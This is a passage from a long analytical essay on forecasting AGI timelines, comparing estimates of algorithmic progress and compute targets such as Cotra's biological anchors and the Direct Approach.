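Reasoning at the time of use creates a separate problem. A reasoning model can write thousands of words of working before it answers, and it often does better when it writes more. Its ability therefore depends partly on how much compute it uses on each question after training. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores. A forecast that relates training compute to ability has to hold the amount of reasoning constant, because otherwise gains from longer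 reasoning will look like gains from a larger training run.

Chip counts are also an incomplete measure of the supply of reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether to count all of a developer's compute

Because of these changes, a forecaster might measure all the compute a developer uses instead of training compute alone. GPT-5 is the best case for doing so. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, while OpenAI's R&D compute rose. A measure that includes compute for experiments, synthetic data and reasoning would have risen along with ability. *AI in 2030* argues more generally that compute for both training and use improves what AI can do, and that the most important new algorithms are mainly ways of using more compute.

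The main objection to including experimental compute in the total is that it counts experiments twice. Experiments are one way developers find better algorithms, and the formula for effective compute already multiplies by algorithmic progress. Forecasters would also have to change the compute target, which they state as the training compute of one model.

Total compute also includes the work of serving customers, which does little to improve the next model, and the share used for this can change quickly. Anthropic's total compute cost rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but Tom's Hardware estimates that the part for training, research and internal use rose about 4.9-fold. The share for serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%.

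Total compute explains recent progress better, but the objection to using it in this formula is decisive. The formula should keep training compute, and R&D compute is more useful as evidence of whether algorithmic progress can continue. A forecaster who prefers total compute needs a new target and has to remove the part of algorithmic progress that comes from experiments.

### The missing figures for 2026

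By October 2026, no one outside the developers appears to have published an estimate of the training compute for any of that year's closed frontier models (leading models that their developers do not release for download). None of the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November, provides one, although one entry ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch's capabilities index, with a score of 166. Epoch's prediction about GPT-6 therefore remains untested.

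For now, forecasters have to enter a range for present compute. A reasonable low end is the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, since at least one developer has probably trained at that scale. The high end can be the 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the first example, although linked sites or 8-bit training could exceed it. The high figure is about eight times the low one, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, choosing the low figure makes the forecast date about eleven months later.

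## Measuring algorithmic progress

To compare a training run with a compute target, a forecaster also needs to know how much algorithms have improved. Researchers estimate this by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and measuring how much less compute later methods need to reach it. If one developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score in 2022 and another needs 10²³ FLOP to reach the same score in 2024, algorithms have improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. "Algorithms" here usually means everything except the amount of compute, including better training data.

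### AlexNet from 2012 to 2019

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took public code for a series of later classifiers, trained each one until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this training required. They multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

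GoogLeNet, the first improvement on AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes but more than twice as many operations per pass, a 4.3-fold gain overall. By 2019 EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the operations per pass, so it matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months, or about a 1.7-fold gain a year. *From AGI to ASI* cites their work as evidence for a threefold yearly gain, which is much faster than they found.

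Small choices affect the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The task matters even more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years.

They also thought that their method missed most of the progress. It measures progress only after some system first reaches a level of performance, so it leaves out the ideas that made that level reachable. In their example, scaling up an earlier game-playing program to the level of AlphaGo, which beat top human Go players, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used.

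Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the two trends. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithms had improved 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, but forecasters adopted the approach, and Ajeya Cotra drew on the 2020 figure for Bio Anchors.

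### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, without retraining any of them. All were tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called Penn Treebank. The paper fits a scaling law to these results in which a model's parameters and training data each become more effective at a constant yearly rate. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means compute efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

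The real uncertainty is wider, because the fit assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the fit can't separate the effects of method and size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The article also gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for the 2024 estimate, recalculated with newer data.

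Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with scores on 38 benchmarks. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using models that had taken several of the same tests to link the easy tests with the hard ones. To get from ability to algorithmic progress they needed two numbers:

- The effect of compute alone. Meta trained three families of Llama models, each in four sizes and with one recipe per family. Within a family, ability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute.
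- The yearly improvement that compute does not explain. Among the most capable models at each date, this was 0.297 points.

Dividing the second number (0.297) by the first (0.168) and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6, so the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. The first number is the weak point because it comes from twelve models by one company. Taken separately, the first two Llama families imply 5-fold and 4-fold gains a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Across the families, the confidence intervals run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

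The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he fitted a trend line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. In the median trend, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A mean that Scher weighted by judgement gives about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

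| Estimate | Models | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly language models, to 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× (95%, across families) |
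| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%, his own judgement) |

Scher's lines often pass through only a handful of models, and their slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, argued that this spread makes the method unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. Shah then withdrew that part of his criticism. He and Scher did not disagree much about the near future. Shah's forecast for one level of the index implied a drop of about 13-fold over the next year, although he expected the index to overstate real progress.

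Epoch AI gives an example of how misleading this kind of line can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Most of the difference probably came from the two companies' methods rather than from improvements made in July 2025.

### Catching up, moving the frontier and post-training

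The estimates also differ because they measure different kinds of progress. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly the training compute needed for an existing ability falls. A developer that is catching up has advantages the leader lacked. It knows the result is possible, and it can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

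A forecast of AGI needs the rate of progress at the frontier, meaning how much further the best new methods take a developer who is already ahead, because the first AGI cannot be distilled from an existing one. Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by how much it would cost to scale up old models until they matched new ones, and developers almost never run that experiment. Frontier progress could be slower than catch-up because it gets no help from distillation. It could also be faster, since the ideas behind a new ability may save enormous amounts of compute without anyone observing the savings.

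Post-training is a third source of gains, and estimates based on text prediction leave it out. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the improvement over 18 months therefore came from post-training. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is right, a measure of pre-training alone would have shown almost no progress at OpenAI during that time.

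A forecast of AGI has to count these gains, but they are hard to convert into a yearly rate. The roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models happened only once. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, adding a single tenfold gain to present effective compute brings the forecast date forward by about a year. Assuming an extra tenfold gain every year would halve the wait, but one past success is weak evidence for that assumption.

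Of the published estimates, the sixfold figure from 2025 is closest to what is needed to forecast AGI. It tracks the most capable models, excludes distilled ones, and captures some of the effect of post-training through benchmark scores. Its main bias is probably upward, because developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. A guess published by Epoch AI puts the rate including post-training at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though its author says the number might be different on another day.

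### Where the gains come from

*From AGI to ASI* attributes algorithmic progress mostly to many small changes that add up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

In one study, researchers started from a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time, such as a newer way of encoding word order or a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training). Most of these improvements reduced the computing power needed for training by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change to the modern type of network, they reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that activate only some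 of their parts at a time (mixtures of experts) brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues had put the gain over roughly the same period at 22,000-fold, but it warned that this was an extrapolation and that its data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. Until 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which read text one word at a time. The transformer then replaced them. When the researchers trained both types at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives even an early transformer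 a 352-fold advantage.

DeepMind's Chinchilla research produced a second gain of this kind in 2022. It corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and the correction matters more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this gain at 3.7-fold for 2023. Multiplying it by the transformer's gain and by 2.6-fold from everything else gives a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training a tiny model with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold.

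The weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend them by about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Varying the measured gap by 25% changes the totals, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports this pattern. It estimates the transformer's advantage at 10-fold to 50-fold in large runs, while multi-query attention, another well-known change, saves no compute in training.

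Better data is the main rival explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. He thinks new algorithms have recently begun to matter more, after developers spent 2022 to 2024 mostly scaling up models and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare model designs and training data from 2019 with those from 2025, and also credit data with most of the improvement. But they call it naive to conclude that work on the models was unimportant.

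The explanations based on better data and scale-dependent algorithms could both be right, since the gain from better data may itself depend on scale. Epoch AI points out that better data can explain why models have recently improved with little extra training compute, while scale-dependent algorithms cannot. But training on synthetic data from a larger model is a form of distillation, so some of that improvement is smaller models catching up with larger ones and would not help forecast AGI.

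### Why the two growth rates may not multiply

*From AGI to ASI* calculates tenfold yearly growth by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down. This works as a description of past growth, but using it as a forecast assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if developers stopped building larger clusters.

The transformer is a counterexample to that assumption because its advantage over an LSTM depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer's advantage grows about 63% a year because developers train larger models, with compute in notable models growing 4.1-fold a year. If the same relationship held while compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would grow only about 15% a year. A forecaster who accounted for the slowdown in compute but kept the 63% rate would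 expect effective compute to grow tenfold in 2.6 years, when it would take 4.2.

The result also depends on the older method used as the baseline. The 63% figure comes from a comparison with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so its yearly progress relative to the transformer is zero.

Some forecasts, such as Davidson's, set a compute target that assumes the algorithms of 2020. Those algorithms already included the transformer, which supplies 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Applying the average rate of progress since 2012 to the years after 2020 therefore assumes that researchers keep finding changes as important as the transformer. Reasoning models may be one such change, but a forecast that uses the average rate should state that it assumes further discoveries.

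Multiplying the rates is still reasonable if compute keeps growing at about its past pace, because the gains from scale will continue. If chips, money or electricity run short, forecasters should lower their estimate of algorithmic progress too. Nobody knows by how much, because even the largest experiments are far smaller than a frontier run.

### How much the rate changes the date

The table uses the earlier example, in which the largest training run is 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and training compute grows fourfold a year. It applies four rates of algorithmic progress to a target of 10³² FLOP with today's algorithms and to Davidson's median of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

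| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to 10³² FLOP (today's algorithms) | Years to 10³⁶ FLOP (2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3× | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10× | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Raising the rate of progress from threefold to sixfold moves the date by one year with today's algorithms and by about two and a half years with those of 2020. The older base year makes the forecast more sensitive because the rate then determines both how much six years of past progress have added to the 2026 run and how fast effective compute grows from now on.

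If algorithms improved 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the 2026 run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10³⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is sixteen times Davidson's median requirement for AGI, so AGI should already exist. Scher's 60-fold rate would overshoot by even more. A forecaster therefore has to either raise the target or accept a lower rate for the frontier. For a central forecast, three- to sixfold a year is easier to defend than tenfold or more, and repeating the forecast at twofold and tenfold would show how much the answer depends on the rate.

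### Methods that developers keep to themselves

Outsiders cannot narrow this range much further because the leading developers do not publish their methods. The data also omits closed models that lack compute figures, and researchers disagree about which way this biases the results. Scher thinks OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less compute, in which case including it would lower his estimate for that level. Shah expects leaving out closed models usually makes estimates too low.

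A laboratory may also use a new method for months before outsiders see any sign of it, so the published record lags behind the frontier by an unknown amount. Even less is public about post-training compute, which researchers would need to know to measure post-training progress properly.

Insiders have given their own estimates without supporting evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy contains an informal estimate of threefold for post-training but gives no reasoning. These figures are close to the threefold result for pre-training and to another threefold estimate for the cost of running models, but the same article argues that the similarity is a misleading coincidence because the figures measure different things.

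A developer could settle part of the question by training a model with 2020 methods but far more compute than anyone used in 2020, and publishing how it compares with a current model. This would directly test the comparison on which effective compute depends, but it would use expensive chips to build a model with little other use.

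## Setting the compute target from the human brain

Forecasters who have measured algorithmic progress still need to set a compute target. Many derive it from the human brain, because the brain is the only known system that can do everything AGI would have to do. They call such a target a brain anchor, or biological anchor.

### Comparing computers with the brain

For the earliest of these forecasts, forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, extended the trend in computer speed, and expected human-level AI at about the time an affordable machine would match the brain. In 1988, Moravec used this method to arrive at a date of 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted human-level AI by 2029 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and still held to that date in 2024. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who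 had read Kurzweil's book, wrote in 2011 that he expected AGI around 2028. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

A comparison of speeds leaves out software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this. Moravec argued that computing power set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of a later book to software.

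### The brain's operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on a method that counts events at synapses, the connections between neurons:

operations per second = synapses × firing events per synapse per second × operations per event

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each is activated roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ activations a second. If a computer needs between one and about a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of each activation, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the range Carlsmith found plausible.

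Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. He took AI systems that do a job similar to that of the retina or the visual cortex and scaled up their computing needs to the size of the whole brain. He also set a ceiling using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

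His figure is an amount of compute that would be enough with the right software, which might be very hard to create. A machine that works differently from the brain might need much less.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 is about as fast as a human brain, and Colossus 2 matches the combined speed of more than a million brains. Memory and the connections between chips also matter, but if raw speed were the main obstacle, AGI would probably exist by now.

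### Running a brain and training one

Developers also have to train the system, which takes far more computation than running it once because training means running it repeatedly while adjusting it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself during training. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

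The compute needed to train a network is related to the compute needed to run it, because a larger network needs more operations each time it runs and usually needs more training data. The brain's speed can therefore help a forecaster estimate training compute, if the forecaster has a separate estimate of the length of training. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain's speed this way in Bio Anchors.

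### The six anchors in Bio Anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. She defined TAI as AI that would raise economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% to 30% a year. TAI is not quite the same as AGI because it is defined by its economic effect, but she thought a single model with that effect would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

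She described six anchors and gave each a weight, which was her probability that the true requirement was roughly what that anchor implied.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that performs ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain, with horizons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
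| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short, with horizons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for short, with horizons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

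Later accounts sometimes misreport these numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵ for evolution, and an online text from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Cotra's own text mistakenly starts the long-horizon range at 8.8 hours. The range must start at about 12 days to have the width and one-year median she gives.

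The **lifetime** estimate starts from a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because AI learns much less efficiently than people. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, reasoning that companies could already afford such runs and would have profited enormously if they worked. This moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

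**Evolution.** Cotra assumed that the average ancestor of humans had a nervous system about the size of a nematode's (a tiny worm), which performed 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, their nervous systems together performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

**Neural networks.** These three anchors have 65% of the weight between them and use the same formula:

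training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

The seconds are "subjective", meaning time as it would pass for a model thinking at human speed. The horizon is how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

Cotra set the model's speed at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for a design cruder than the brain's. From existing networks, she estimated that a model of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She based the number of horizons on research into how much data networks of different sizes need. In that research, the amount of data grows with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8.

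Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. With a one-hour horizon, 10¹¹ FLOP per second and three billion parameters, the model would need about 65 billion horizons and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. This would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought could explain why nobody had done it.

The **genome anchor** assumes that researchers only have to find about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. That is about 750 million, far fewer than the number of synapses the genome helps to build, so training would need far fewer horizons. Even with horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median compute requirement is about 30,000 times lower than for the long-horizon network. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact network. She added that if this anchor were right, training a network to learn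 video games quickly should have cost only a few million dollars, and somebody would probably have done it by 2020.

### The horizon as a matter of judgement

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The short and long anchors describe the same network and differ by seven orders of magnitude only because of the horizon.

Her argument for long horizons begins with how quickly people learn. She doubted that researchers could hand-write a procedure that learned as efficiently as a person, so she thought training would have to discover one, as evolution did. Evolution selected organisms over generations of months or years, and training might have to evaluate learning procedures over similarly long periods.

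She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour they know will lead to good results later, much as parents reward children for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

Most training would probably mix horizons, and the compute target is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with longer horizons, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%, a difference that changes the compute target by about five orders of magnitude. Forecasters in 2020 could not have chosen between the two shares from what was known about the brain.

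### Yudkowsky's objections

Cotra turned her compute figures into dates by projecting chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected AI sooner and rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the computation used by a brain, or by evolution, is no guide to how much a machine of a different design will need. He noted that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts.

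Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Bio Anchors. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. This is a more modest claim, but even the upper limit is not secure. Cotra is 90% confident that the compute in the evolution anchor would be enough, assuming that developers also have the data and simulated environments for such a run. The anchor counts only the computation inside animals, not any needed to simulate the world in which they competed.

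Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought Moravec went wrong by ignoring training. He placed the right anchor for training compute somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner extracts as much as it can from experience. New methods would move AI towards the childhood end and so reduce the compute it needed. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to reach AGI, he thought researchers would probably find something better before then.

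In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander finds that no such shift has happened and that scaling laws have mostly held. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count. That is debatable, since a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed their effect. Still, developers built reasoning models on the existing kind of network, and a roughly tenfold saving is one order of magnitude, while Cotra's anchors span thirteen. Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's, as most forecasters now do, but events so far have not supported his reason for expecting them.

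### Growth inputs and the retrospective

Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the elaborate structure of Bio Anchors obscured a simple assumption, that if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any target, even a rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one was still useful because it calculated when the target would become affordable.

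Nostalgebraist noted in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper on image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other, though it turned out to matter most.

The retrospective uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's later extension of Bio Anchors with data and projections from Epoch AI. Most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's original report.

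| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, and in 2020 that required foreseeing the enormous data centres of the following years. They underestimated training compute partly because they ignored the growing length of training runs. Errors in forecasting algorithmic progress account for about three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

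GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. In a rough calculation, developers would reach it by about 2041 if growth were 3.6-fold a year, and by about 2031 if it were 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow over the century. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model and got 2030.

Cotra used a lower rate than the 1.7-fold yearly gain Hernandez and Brown had found, reasoning that researchers had aimed directly at the image test, whereas nobody could yet aim directly at transformative AI. An older study of six other areas of computing suggested that the compute needed to do a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months, a gain of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Even the fastest of these rates would have moved the rough date only from 2041 to about 2036, so the evidence available in 2020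 could not have produced the right answer, though it could have produced a much wider range of answers.

Cotra instead put most of her effort into the compute target. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for the target spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent relatively little time on the growth inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that her forecast was overconfident because she used single values where she should have used ranges. He also thought algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, and in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he judged 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

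### Whether the right input would have rescued the method

Alexander concludes that one bad estimate spoiled an otherwise good forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that a correct estimate of algorithmic progress might not have helped. The commenter suggested that social pressure may already have determined which dates would sound respectable. If so, Cotra would have adjusted some other input until the model gave such a date, without meaning to deceive anyone.

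Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to choose inputs that would protect a conclusion, because Hernandez and Brown was the only study of its kind and her other inputs were roughly right. The reader pointed to her 2022 update, which lists about five changes that bring the date forward, none of which simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra attributed them mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. This shows that she had room to choose, but not that she used it to protect a conclusion, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle whether she did.

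More seriously, correcting the growth rate does not support the target. Alexander counts the corrected date of 2030 as a success because it agrees with what many forecasters now expect. But those forecasters look at the same growth in compute and algorithms, so their agreement is weak evidence. Only the arrival of AGI would test the target.

### Why the strange anchors hardly matter

Alexander reports that basing part of the forecast on nematodes, which many readers found absurd, made little difference. He says the result barely changes if the forecast keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

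This is because the weights on either side of the medium-horizon anchor are equal. The three anchors below it total 35%, as do the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these" together. The median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon range, and would stay there if all the others were removed. Dropping only the lifetime and evolution anchors moves the median from the 50th percentile of that range to about the 42nd, ignoring the overlap between anchors.

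Alexander leaves open whether this was the method working as intended or good luck. The balance between high and low anchors came from Cotra's judgement, so it can't count as independent support for the answer. A forecaster who gave the short-horizon anchor 60% of the weight would get a median near 10³¹ FLOP, about three and a half orders of magnitude lower. That would bring the date forward by about six years at the growth Cotra assumed, but by only a little over three at 10.7-fold a year, because an error in the target shifts the date less when effective compute grows faster.

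Evidence since 2020 gives some reason to change the weights. Alexander says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. He confuses the length of a task with the horizon in Cotra's formula. Her short-horizon anchor assumes that feedback over short periods is enough to train a model that can also handle long tasks. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word, so their success at tasks lasting hours supports that assumption, but only partly, because developers now also train models on long attempts at whole problems.

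By contrast, the absence of AGI so far should raise estimates of the compute required. Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already tried, and a forecaster can repeat that step with newer figures. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 70 times the median of the lifetime anchor, so this anchor should lose most of the small weight it had. The median of the short-horizon anchor is still about 14 times larger than the run.

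## Setting the compute target from trends in AI ability

A brain anchor gives forecasters almost no predictions about the models developers build on the way to AGI, so those who want a target they can test start from the models instead. They plot ability against effective compute, decide what level of ability would count as AGI, and extend the trend to estimate the compute needed to reach it. This requires a scale of ability that covers both today's models and AGI, and choosing one takes as much judgement as choosing a brain anchor.

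### The Direct Approach

Scaling laws connect compute with a language model's loss, but the loss alone isn't enough to tell what work a model could do. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to interpret the loss, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They imagine an expert who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more the expert has to read before being sure.

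Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even someone who knew exactly how people write could not always guess the next word. The excess above that level measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing. It is also the average evidence that each token (a word or piece of a word) gives to an ideal judge. If the judge starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, then

tokens read ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ excess loss per token

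The 1.76 follows from the 90% threshold when loss is measured in natural-logarithm units. The slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. Human judges need more because they overlook most of the evidence. A forecaster chooses the length of text over which the model should pass as an expert, calculates the excess loss this allows, and uses a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach it.

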